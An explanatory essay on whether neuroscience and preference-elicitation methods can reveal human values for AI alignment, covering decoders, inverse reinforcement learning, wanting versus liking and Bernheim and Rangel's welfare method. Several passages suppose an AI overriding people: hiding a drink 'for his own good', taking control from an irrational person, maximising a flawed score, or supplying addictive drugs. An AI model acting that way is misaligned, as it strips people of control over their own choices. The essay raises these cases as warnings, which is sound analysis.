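Successful decoding can seem to show that the brain holds a value for each option, but it would succeed on the heuristics view too. Suppose that a woman chooses snacks by a fixed rule: take the sweet one, and if both or neither are sweet, take the crunchy one. Her brain registers sweetness and crunchiness but never combines them. A researcher trains a decoder on her brain activity and her choices, and it learns this formula:

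score = 4 × sweet + 2 × crunchy

Each feature counts as 1 if the snack has it and 0 if it doesn't:

| Snack | Sweet | Crunchy | Decoder's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginger biscuit | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Marshmallow | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Crisps | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She always takes the snack with the higher score, so the decoder predicts every choice correctly. But the scores exist only in the researcher's computer. A formula with weights of 10 and 1 would predict the same choices, so we can't tell from the scores how much more she likes a marshmallow than crisps. The decoder learned the weights from her choices and used the brain data only to identify each snack's features.

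Something similar may happen in real studies. Van der Laan and colleagues predicted food choices partly from the middle occipital gyrus, an area that processes what people see. If people liked certain designs, a decoder could predict their choices by recognising the designs, without any signal for value. Decoding would also work on the repeater in the apartment example, because the canal address triggers a tendency to accept it.

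McNamee and colleagues' method provides a harder test, because a decoder that depends on sweetness should fail on headphones. Satiety provides another, as it did with the monkeys. If the woman loses her taste for sugar, a decoder that relies on features will still predict that she'll choose the marshmallow, while one that reads a value signal should change its prediction. The difference matters most to an elicitor when options are unfamiliar or tastes are changing, which is also when past choices are least informative.

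### Plans to train AI systems on brain data

Some researchers hope to use brain recordings to make AI systems behave more as people would want. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses several ways to do this, including giving already trained AI models further training on brain data (fine-tuning) and inferring the brain's reward functions.

The argument for fine-tuning on brain data is that text and choices record only the results of thinking, so a model trained on them can learn to match people's answers by a shortcut and then fail badly in situations unlike those it trained on. Brain data might also teach it something about how people reach their answers. Mineault and colleagues expect this to help most where people find it hard to explain themselves or give reliable labels, as with moral judgement, trust and intent. They describe an experiment in which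 speech models got better at tasks that depend on meaning after training on brain scans of people listening to stories. But they had not yet seen a clear demonstration directly relevant to safety.

One attempt to get closer to human values used brain scans of people judging short moral scenarios, such as someone accidentally harming another person. The researchers reduced each scan to 1,024 numbers and fine-tuned four language models to predict them. The fine-tuned models were not consistently better at recognising wrong actions in a standard set of questions than models trained only on those questions. The largest gain, about 2.5 percentage points for one model, was within the margin of error.

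The models also became no better at predicting the brain activity, so they had apparently learned little from the scans. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether brain data would improve a model's moral judgements. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data.

Mineault and colleagues name noise and cost as the main bottlenecks. To estimate how brain activity relates to a model's internal activity, researchers would need at least tens of hours of recordings from each person, and ideally hundreds. Brain data would also have to provide information that behaviour can't, or provide it more cheaply. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second. In the studies they compare, electrodes in or on the brain reached about 13 bits per second when decoding speech, and functional imaging reached about 7 when decoding text. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy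 (fNIRS), a cheaper method that shines light through the skull, reached less than 0.1.

Those rates come from tasks such as spelling and speaking, and decoded preferences contain much less information. A truthful answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit. If a decoder is right 60 per cent of the time, each reading carries:

1 + 0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits

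It would take more than 30 independent readings to provide as much information as one honest answer.

The plan to infer reward functions has different problems. One method is to train artificial networks for different goals and check which one develops activity most like the brain's. In principle, the best match would reveal the brain's goals. But two networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English, were equally good at predicting brain responses in people who spoke only English. Networks' scores for matching the visual system have also barely improved in six years. Mineault and colleagues conclude that these comparisons can't yet identify the brain's goals.

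Another method starts from dopamine. If dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, a researcher could rearrange the formula for the error to find the reward:

reward = error + *V*(situation a moment ago) − *V*(situation now)

The researcher would also need to know *V*, the reward the person expected from each situation. In theory, *V* results from all the person's past prediction errors, but nobody has a record of those for an adult. Mineault and colleagues add that dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals, which would complicate the calculation.

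Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour, but many sets of rewards explain any behaviour equally well. For instance, anything a person does is consistent with all outcomes being equally rewarding, because no action would then be a mistake. Researchers therefore have to make an assumption about how rationally people act. Mineault and colleagues think that brain data could help narrow the possibilities, but few people have tried this, and current methods work only for simple problems. The brain's rewards also change as needs are met and as people age.

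Even with a complete account of those rewards, someone would have to judge which ones should become goals for an AI system, because the brain data don't settle that. Mineault and colleagues would want to leave out rewards that lead to aggression or a desire for power, and keep others, such as those that support cooperation.

Recent experiments have the more limited aim of replacing a person's spoken or typed feedback with brain signals while an AI system learns. When people see a mistake, their EEG changes within a fraction of a second. In 2025, Suzie Kim and colleagues used a decoder that detects this change to reward a simulated robot arm as it learned to pick up and put down objects. They reported that the arm performed about as well as one trained with detailed, hand-written rewards.

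In the same year, Julia Santaniello and colleagues recorded 25 people with fNIRS while an AI system controlled a robot or played simple video games. They trained decoders to classify the system's performance from the recordings. The average score was 67 per cent with two levels of performance and 46 per cent with three. A decoder trained on other people improved considerably after further training on a little data from the new person, which again shows that these models transfer poorly between people.

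In both experiments, the researchers had already decided what counted as good performance, such as landing a spacecraft safely. The brain signals helped show whether the system was meeting this known goal, but not whether the person cared about it.

*Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* proposes to use signals closer to preference. It models a hypothetical assistive device that would read activity in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex, forecast how that activity will develop, and use the forecast to predict the monkey's choice, so that it could start helping sooner. This task would be easier than most preference elicitation, because the device would need to predict only one choice at a time and the monkey's next action would soon show whether the prediction was right.

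## Would knowing the brain's mechanism settle what a person values?

A man takes tea whenever someone offers him tea or coffee. He may want tea and choose well, want coffee and choose badly, or want neither and take tea out of habit. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning to infer goals from behaviour face this ambiguity, and they usually assume that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is far more complicated, so this assumption may lead to systematic mistakes.

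Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer could learn without it. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour π:

*p*(*R*) = π

The planner includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only π, and many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same π. For the tea drinker, they include:

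| | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Take the drink with the higher reward |
| Wants coffee and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Take the drink with the lower reward |
| Wants neither | 0 | 0 | Take tea whatever the rewards |

Watching him in more situations doesn't help. Suppose he switches to coffee when tea costs over £3 more. Perhaps tea is worth £3 more to him, or perhaps he prefers coffee and enjoys spending money, but acts against both preferences. He may also just have a habit that depends on the price. Asking him doesn't help either, because answering is also an action, and a man who always chose badly would give the wrong answer too.

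How an AI system explains a person's choice affects what it does for him. If he picks tea and the system thinks he wanted coffee but chose badly, it might hide the tea for his own good. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as it could would take control away from that person. They also draw on a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that if a system knows nothing about how well people choose, then whatever it does, it will fall short for some possible wishes by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

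### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A planner and a reward function together generate the person's behaviour, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The habit explanation only adds that the person wants nothing, so it is hardly more complicated than the behaviour and is always among the simplest explanations. If the shortest program for everything a person would do had a million lines, no explanation could be much shorter, and the habit explanation might need a million and ten lines.

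Choosing the simplest explanation also can't tell us whether a person wants something or its opposite. A program that looks for the smallest number is about as long as one that looks for the largest. Every sensible account of a person therefore has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account is probably longer than the habit explanation, because it has to specify exactly how irrational the person is. For the experiment with social security numbers, it would have to include how much of each student's bid came from the digits, and why the digits affected bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known gambling problem,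 and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This part of the case is a conjecture. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that, by similar reasoning, physicists could not use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. If brains contain something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might include both. The sensible account would then be among the simplest, but so would the habit explanation and the mirror image.

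People infer one another's wishes with some success, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what it is reasonable to want and do. Researchers can build such assumptions into their methods. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model to infer goals from behaviour, using tasks where people's goals are already known. This works only if people pursue unknown goals in much the same way as known ones.

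*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) instead assumes that the person chooses badly at first but improves. In one version, the person's average loss, compared with always making the best single choice, shrinks towards zero. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences from such a person, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. If the tea drinker is such a learner and still takes tea after many years, he probably wants it. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, which excludes a man who goes on choosing badly for ever.

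### What a recording would add

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside someone's head would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her full house loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She decides to call (match his bet and compare hands). She might be following either of these procedures:

- To win money, estimate the chance of winning from the cards, and call if it is above a half.
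- To flatter Bob by losing to him, estimate the chance of winning from his behaviour, and call if it is below a half.

Someone who could read the procedure would know whether Alice wanted Bob's money or Bob himself, if they knew what each part represented. No signal in a brain is labelled "chance of winning", so researchers would have to find out what each one represents, perhaps by changing Bob's manner while keeping the cards the same. Even if they labelled every signal correctly, the second procedure would also fit a woman who wants money and plays badly. To rule out that possibility, we have to assume that Alice tends to act in ways that get her what she wants.

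A recording could similarly rule out some explanations of the tea drinker. Suppose his brain produces a separate signal for each drink, and artificially boosting the coffee signal makes him take coffee. Then he isn't following a fixed habit of taking tea. But the recording doesn't show whether a stronger signal means "better" or "worse". Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire less as value rises, and researchers work out from the subjects' choices which direction means "better".

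The recording might also reveal two conflicting signals, one that drives him to choose tea and another that shows he enjoys coffee more. To say what he values, researchers would have to decide which of these processes counts as valuing.

### Wanting without liking

This kind of disagreement does occur. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought wanting a reward and liking it always went together. The leading theory, from Roy Wise, was that dopamine produced pleasure, so blocking dopamine should have made sweet food less pleasant.

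To test this, Berridge's group needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on motivation. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that the amount an animal eats isn't such a measure, because an animal has to want food before it will eat it. The researchers instead put a taste directly into a rat's mouth and watched its face. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

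*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the results. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in their striatum never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they licked their lips at sweetness as much as normal rats did. They also learned to gape at a sweet taste after training that made it aversive, so their reactions weren't just a fixed reflex. In other rats, stimulating the dopamine system made them pursue and eat more food without liking it any more.

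An observer who inferred the dopamine-depleted rats' values from their behaviour would correctly conclude that they wanted nothing, but would miss that they still liked sugar.

A rat's facial expressions can't show what it feels, but people can describe their pleasure. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards. In other research, people's choices revealed a want that they did not report. Marian Fischman let cocaine users choose between two buttons that each delivered an infusion. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too low to produce any feeling or measurable effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

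Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more reactive, so that people want a drug more and more without liking it more. Some people have intense urges for a drug that they no longer expect to enjoy and sincerely wish to give up. A researcher could measure the urge, the enjoyment and perhaps the wish to quit. Most of us would say the wish to quit is closest to what the person values, but we couldn't learn that from the measurements.

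Neuroeconomists infer subjective value from choices, which in effect defines it as wanting. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that this approach captures only wanting. By that measure, Fischman's participants valued the low dose of cocaine.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out a rival theory by Edmund Rolls, in which a single specification of a goal, genetic or learned, makes an animal work for a reward and also produces its emotion on receiving it. This is efficient, since evolution doesn't have to specify each goal twice. Rolls treats Berridge's "wanting" as a learned approach to rewards, which can influence other actions. If Rolls is right, wanting and liking should usually agree, and a measure of either would often be good enough. Much of the evidence against him comes from brain damage, drugs and addiction, so the two may seldom differ in everyday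 life. But someone eliciting values would still need a way to recognise the exceptions.

### No outside standard

Hayden and Niv describe a more general difficulty. Suppose researchers found neurons whose firing matched a person's preferences perfectly, and anything that changed the preferences also changed the firing. Those neurons might encode what things are worth to the person, or they might encode only preference. To tell which, the researchers would need a case where the person preferred one thing even though another was worth more to them. But they infer worth from preference, so they could never identify such a case. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem, because value has no external frame of reference.

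Experiments that change people's preferences without changing the items on offer don't rule out explicit values in the brain, because the items may have become worth more to those people. Hayden and Niv argue that if value can shift with every recent event, it explains nothing that the events don't already explain.

The makers of early thermometers had no independent measure of temperature to check them against, so scientists looked for instruments that gave consistent readings and agreed with one another. This suggests that we can sometimes check measures of value against one another too. If a thirsty woman chooses water, enjoys it and is glad of it afterwards, we have little reason to doubt that she valued it. But measures of value often disagree, as when people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. More precise instruments won't remove that disagreement if the brain forms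 different preferences in response to different questions.

Researchers could also test whether a signal behaves like a quantity, for example with Hayden and Niv's additivity test. They could do this without first finding a case where value and preference differ. But the brain might add up urges as well as pleasures, so passing the test wouldn't show that the signal measured what the person values.

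A more practical answer is to choose a standard, such as what people prefer when they are sober, well informed and have had time to think. Researchers could then look for a brain signal that follows a cocaine user's considered preference even as he reaches for the drug, which would let them detect a gap between what he chooses and what he values. But the standard depends on a judgement about which preferences should have authority, and researchers need to talk to people to apply it.

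### Garrett Baker's argument

Some AI alignment researchers are more optimistic about neuroscience. In 2024, Garrett Baker argued that the brain is a working example of a system with human values, so researchers could study it scientifically without first resolving many philosophical questions. He also expected the findings to transfer to AI, because artificial and biological neural networks probably work for some of the same reasons. He hoped the brain contains clean values, or clean generators of values, which researchers could understand without understanding everything else.

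Baker was much more pessimistic about the possibility that human morality depends on every computation in the brain. In that case, an AI system that does less than a whole brain must leave out something necessary, so training a model on people's ratings of its answers would fail, as would other methods of learning values. Only a digital emulation of a human brain would be aligned.

One commenter replied that Baker had combined two different claims. The first is that the brain represents values so cleanly that researchers could find them just by examining it. The second is that values can be separated from everything else, but only once researchers have decided what they are looking for. The experiments on wanting and liking support the commenter. Dopamine is one of the better candidates for a common scale in the brain, yet an AI system that maximised dopamine-driven wanting could do so by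 supplying people with addictive drugs.

Another commenter compared moral reasoning to a puddle, which fits its hole perfectly because the hole shaped it. Similarly, people's moral reasoning depends on their surroundings, their relationships and the limits of their brains. The same algorithms might no longer produce behaviour we would recognise as moral if they were copied into a brain hundreds of times larger.

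Baker answered that most people would find it hard to lose their drive not to kill their friends and family, even in such a brain. He thought that finding which conditions keep a person's values stable was a technical problem, though possibly a hard one. He is partly right, since researchers could study how values change with circumstances, but they would also have to decide which circumstances to preserve. For example, a man may be honest partly because he fears getting caught, and a brain scan couldn't settle whether an AI system that acts on his values should share that fear.

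### Would untidy values make alignment impossible?

Baker's pessimistic conclusion doesn't follow from a lack of clean values alone. The woman who chose snacks by sweetness and then crunchiness had no value quantity in her brain, but two lines describe her choices completely. Shard theory likewise describes values as heuristics that depend on context, without claiming that every computation in the brain is part of them. People who lose their sight through brain damage don't normally lose their sense of fairness, so at least some of what the brain does seems unnecessary to their values. How much is unclear, because damage to the hippocampus, which few would have linked to morality, changes people's answers to trolley problems.

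Even if the whole brain were needed to produce a person's values, a much simpler model might represent them well enough for many purposes. For example, a close friend can often predict what we would find unfair without simulating our neurons.

How accurate a model of a person's values has to be depends on how the AI system uses it. Suppose a model scores ordinary plans from 0 to 10 and is never wrong by more than a point, but scores one very strange plan at 12 when the person would rate it −100. A system that chooses among ordinary plans will serve the person well, but one that searches every possible plan for the highest score will pick the strange one. Untidy values are therefore a serious problem for powerful systems that try to maximise an estimate of what people want, and a smaller one for systems with limited tasks that people can correct.

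An AI system also doesn't need a complete model of someone's values to behave acceptably. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the idea that alignment means matching human preferences, partly because some values may have no common measure. It proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A good accountant follows such standards without knowing everything her clients care about. People would still have to agree on the standards, and AI systems would have to follow them in unfamiliar situations, but neither requires finding an explicit quantity in the brain.

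### Extracting and idealising a decision procedure

The hope of reading values from the brain is older than Baker's argument. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Around 2010, a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that working out this "coherent extrapolated volition", as Yudkowsky called it, was largely a job for neuroscience. Researchers would use data on brains and behaviour to extract the procedure people actually use to make decisions, and then idealise it.

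Extracting a person's decision procedure from their brain would, on its own, reproduce their mistakes. If a man takes a pill because he wrongly believes it will cure him, idealising his procedure would correct the belief and keep the wish to be well. Conflicts between wishes are harder to resolve. A smoker might want a cigarette and also want to be free of the craving, and the result depends on whether the method favours the stronger wish or the one he endorses. June Ku developed a formal method for deriving a single rational utility function from the inconsistent imperatives in a person's brain. Applying it would require a detailed model of how that brain makes decisions, which nobody has.

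Another contributor noted that existing algorithms for learning a utility function treated inconsistent choices as random departures from a true utility function. None of them used the neuroeconomic finding that several valuation systems contribute to human choice. A critic answered that an inexact utility function would be useless, because a powerful system would find the one future that satisfied it in an unintended way. Others thought a rough one might still be worth having in an emergency.

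By the 2020s, the contributor who had argued for neuroscience thought few people were pursuing this route. The rival idea around 2010 had been to emulate wise people and let them work out the answer. Newer proposals seemed to rely less on emulation and more on a powerful AI system that would discover the structure of the human mind on its own.

### Preferences inside mental models

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the 2017 paper with Mindermann, later proposed a way around its result that starts with what he calls partial preferences. When someone thinks "I wish I were rich", they imagine two situations that differ in one respect and favour one of them. Armstrong would work out a person's values from such comparisons within their mental models. Two people could behave identically and have different mental models, so these preferences contain information that behaviour doesn't. He accepts that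 counting them as the person's values is itself a normative assumption.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic critique, summarises the procedure. The procedure sorts preferences by level, with preferences about other preferences higher up, and combines them from the top down into a utility function over whole histories of the world. Armstrong wants a utility function because he expects it to stay more stable than a loose set of preferences if an AI system modifies itself.

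With invented weights, the tea drinker might have these partial preferences:

| Partial preference | Favours | Original weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy the taste of his drink | Tea | 4 | 4 |
| Get more work done | Coffee | 5 | 3 |

He also wishes that work mattered less to him. This preference about his preferences lowers the weight on work from 5 to 3, which changes the overall result from coffee to tea. A strong ordinary preference can still outweigh a weak preference about preferences.

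Most of these preferences won't be in the man's mind at any given moment. Armstrong would infer the rest from what the man would think if asked a brief question that didn't put him in an unusual state of mind. Restricting the questions this way is meant to limit the risk that they create preferences. To interpret the answers in terms of the brain, researchers would have to match internal signals to things in the world, as with Alice's poker hand. Armstrong suggests testing whether the signals predict those things, but warns that researchers could find a convoluted signal that fits almost anything.

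The details have been hard to work out even in theory. In *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, Armstrong admits that his first formal definition couldn't express the simple thought "the more people smile, the better the world is", because it compared two fixed values and the number of smiles can take many. Nobody yet knows how to tell where one mental model in the brain ends and another begins.

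A woman may want more happy minds in the world, but to extend that partial preference to every possible future, an AI system would need to know which physical systems have minds. One commenter doubted that standard machine learning could answer this, and Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. Another commenter argued that people have no complete set of "actual preferences" for the procedure to discover. Armstrong replied that this is one reason he describes the utility function as something to synthesise rather than learn.

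The many ways to group, weight and extend the same partial preferences could produce different utility functions. Armstrong hopes the differences won't matter much, because a strong preference against killing everyone, for example, should steer any reasonable synthesis away from that outcome. How reliably it would do so depends on how well the system recognises such an outcome in circumstances the person never imagined.

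## How should values be elicited if people construct them when asked?

Armstrong's procedure depends on finding out which comparisons people make in their heads. Researchers mostly have to do this by asking questions or watching choices, since brain scans still reveal so little. If people construct their preferences as they answer, the way a researcher asks becomes one of the causes of the answer. The main methods make different assumptions about the mind, so they fail in different ways if the heuristics view is right:

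| Method | What it assumes | What goes wrong under the heuristics view |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ratings | People can say how much they value something | The rating depends on the scale, the wording and what comes to mind |
| Observed choices | Choices follow one stable ranking | A different menu or display prompts a different rule |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | People pursue a reward, apart from random slips | Shortcuts look like rewards that the person doesn't have |
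| Models of the decision process | Researchers can learn a person's rules from their choices | The model may not allow for the person's actual rule |
| Guided reflection | People can recognise what matters to them | The interviewer may suggest the answer |

### Ratings and rewards

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) collected people's ratings of short descriptions of actions, on values such as honesty and fairness. A simulated assistant then chose actions and received the ratings as rewards. It took fewer bad actions while learning, and handled unfamiliar actions better, when its judgements of which actions were similar matched people's. After a penalty for stealing sweets, for example, such an assistant should also avoid acts that people consider similar. But it treats every rating as correct, so if someone rates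 stealing sweets more harshly because they have just read about a robbery, it will apply that harshness to similar acts too.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, usually represents people's random slips with a formula known as Boltzmann rationality:

chance of choosing an option = e^(β × its expected utility) ÷ sum of e^(β × expected utility) over all the options

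β measures how reliably the person chooses. If two options have utilities of 2 and 1, someone with a β of 0 picks the better one half of the time. With a β of 1 they pick it 73 per cent of the time, and with a β of 3, 95 per cent.

The formula treats mistakes as random, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that many are systematic, such as those caused by framing and anchoring. The formula also implies that adding an option can't change the ratio between the chances of choosing the existing ones. But in Sripada's example, two job candidates were equally popular until a third, who resembled the first, took half of the first one's share. With a β of 1, the algorithm would infer from the original choices that the first two candidates were equally good, but from the later choices that the second was better by ln 2, or about 0.69, although neither had changed.

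Reward functions also usually score one moment at a time and add up the scores. This makes it hard to represent the value someone places on keeping promises. Unless each situation's description includes what he has promised, returning a borrowed book gets the same score as giving a book away.

The paper suggests assuming instead that people make good use of limited time and memory, an idea known as resource rationality. An algorithm could then attribute some poor choices to sensible shortcuts and give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. Assuming resource rationality might rule out strange explanations, such as that a man always acts against his own wishes, but it is itself a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

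### Fitting a price to someone who has none

Suppose that a woman compares apartments by a fixed rule. If the rents differ by £100 a month or more, she takes the cheaper apartment, and otherwise she takes the larger one. A researcher watches her make four choices, each between a cheaper apartment and one with 10 square metres more space. The researcher then fits a simple utility function:

value of an apartment = price per square metre × size − monthly rent

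A price of £10 predicts all four choices, so the researcher uses it to predict her choices between apartments that differ in size by other amounts:

| | Extra space | Extra rent | She takes | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original choices | 10 m² | £50 | larger | larger |
| | 10 m² | £80 | larger | larger |
| | 10 m² | £120 | cheaper | cheaper |
| | 10 m² | £200 | cheaper | cheaper |
| New choices | 3 m² | £60 | larger | cheaper |
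| | 5 m² | £90 | larger | cheaper |
| | 25 m² | £150 | cheaper | larger |
| | 30 m² | £200 | cheaper | larger |

The model gets every new choice wrong. Every price per square metre that fits the original choices, between £8 and £12, fails on the new ones. No single price fits all eight choices, because paying £60 for 3 square metres implies a price of more than £20 per square metre, while refusing to pay £150 for 25 square metres implies one of less than £6.

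The researcher might replace the price with a curve on which the first few extra square metres are worth most. That could fit the table, but it would fail once the starting sizes varied. The woman would move from 40 to 70 square metres in ten steps of 3 square metres, paying £60 more a month for each step. No utility function of any shape allows her to pay £600 a month in total for this extra space but refuse to pay £200 for it in a single step.

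### Learning the rule itself

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn people's rules from their choices. Their model first learns how a person edits each feature of an option, for instance by ignoring it or by treating every amount above a threshold as the same. It then compares the totals:

chance of choosing A over B = σ(total of A's edited features − total of B's edited features)

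σ converts the difference into a probability. The way a person edits one feature can also depend on another.

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on data from two earlier studies in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. One study had 15 participants and described each patient's dependants, drinking, crimes and expected extra years of life. The other had 40 participants and used a different list, which included years on the waiting list and obesity. The researchers also simulated five deciders who followed known rules and made 1,000 choices each. They fitted a separate model to each decider with 70 per cent of the choices and tested it on the rest:

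| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (a fixed weight for each feature) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices hardly any better than logistic regression did, but it better described how they might have decided. In the model fitted to one participant, a first dependant counted for much more than a second, and extra years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependants. Logistic regression did not capture either pattern, though it predicted this person's choices almost as accurately (76 per cent against 78). A decision tree captured both patterns but was only 70 per cent accurate.

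Researchers can check the recovered rules only for the simulated deciders, because nobody knows which rules the real participants followed. One simulated decider gave points for having any dependants and for waiting more than six years, and the model recovered both thresholds. But the model gives each patient a total score, so it can't represent circular preferences like those of the woman choosing apartments. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes have such preferences, and they leave open whether an AI system should copy the process people actually use or an idealised version of it.

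### Keeping what no framing reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to learn from inconsistent choices without knowing how people make them. They separate the options from features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how anyone evaluates the result. These include the order of a list, the default option and a number the person has just seen. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the situation.

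Suppose that a man sees the same four apartments on three websites, which emphasise different features. On each website, he chooses whichever available apartment comes first in its row:

| Website emphasises | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Station | Canal | Park | Market |
| Photographs | Canal | Park | Station | Market |
| Travel times | Station | Market | Canal | Park |

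The four apartments form six pairs. His choices on the first two websites agree about four of these pairs, but his choices on all three agree only that Station is better than Market and Canal is better than Park. An adviser could therefore rule out Market and Park but couldn't say whether Station or Canal was better. A fourth website could remove pairs from the ranking but not add any.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that the ranking can be very coarse when choices conflict badly. Suppose a student in the experiment with social security numbers would have paid up to $16 for the keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. Buying it for $10 is then better than not buying it, and buying it for $60 is worse, but at $30 the method can't rank the two options. If the number changed the student's limit by only $2, only prices within that $2 range would be in doubt. Bernheim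 and Rangel prove more generally that as inconsistencies shrink, their ranking approaches the one that standard economics would give.

The method also removes circular preferences. Someone might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but choose A when all three are available. C no longer counts as better than A, because the person chose A when C was available. A still counts as better than B, and B as better than C, but A and C are unranked.

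In another of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. She may really want no jam, or so many flavours may have overwhelmed her. They treat both strawberry jam and nothing as defensible choices.

To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices in which people misperceived what was on offer. For example, when American visitors to Britain step into traffic after looking the wrong way, their choice isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit. Psychology and neuroscience could help identify less obvious mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel argue that drug cues disrupt the way an addicted person's brain forecasts rewards, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide. Using brain data to decide which choices to trust is more modest than using it to decode preferences.

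When people's choices conflict, asking them which to trust may not help. Suppose a man decides on Monday to skip dessert on Friday, but orders it when Friday comes. If we ask him on Monday which decision should count, he is as far in time from the dessert as when he decided to skip it, so his answer can't settle the conflict impartially. Methods that rely on what people prefer after reflection have a similar problem, because reflection is also a situation that can influence the answer.

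In later work, Bernheim defends basing welfare on choice instead of well-being. He argues that inferring well-being from behaviour and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual difficulties.

### When ordinary preference data are enough

The kidney studies partly support using ordinary preference data, since a model with a fixed weight for each feature predicted choices about as well as a more realistic one. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for a recommender system. Simple comparisons are also cheap to collect, and developers have used them to train very large language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, one model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as rewards for training another.

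A wrong theory of how someone chooses can also work well in familiar settings. The fitted price misrepresented how the woman chose apartments, but it correctly predicted her choices between apartments that differed by 10 square metres. A website that offered her only such choices could rely on it. If a film service misjudges what someone likes, the person wastes an evening at most and can correct it with a click. Ordinary data are less suitable when a system must handle unfamiliar options or when people need to check the reasons for its decisions, as they would if it allocated kidneys.

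In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. Most didn't define values and used preferences in their place. Smart and colleagues trace this practice to the economic theory that people's choices reveal what they want. Many of the papers also used language models as stand-ins for human judges. The sample came from papers that cited four influential works on training AI with human preferences or feedback, so these practices are probably less common across the whole field.

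### The reasons behind a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems shouldn't treat preferences as basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. A preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another. If a woman chooses an apartment by the canal, she may want quiet, a pretty view or a short walk to her mother's house. These reasons would lead to different choices if the next canal apartment were above a noisy bar, so an AI system couldn't predict her choice from her preference alone.

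The paper proposes that AI systems learn concepts such as beauty, health and helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate things. These concepts can be complicated to apply. For instance, to judge whether an act was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier. The paper suggests combining what language models have learned about such concepts with more structured models of how people think.

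It proposes modelling a decision in three stages:

1. Evaluate the options separately by each concept that matters.
2. Combine those evaluations into an overall ranking where possible, in a way that suits the context.
3. Choose an action based on that ranking, even if it is incomplete.

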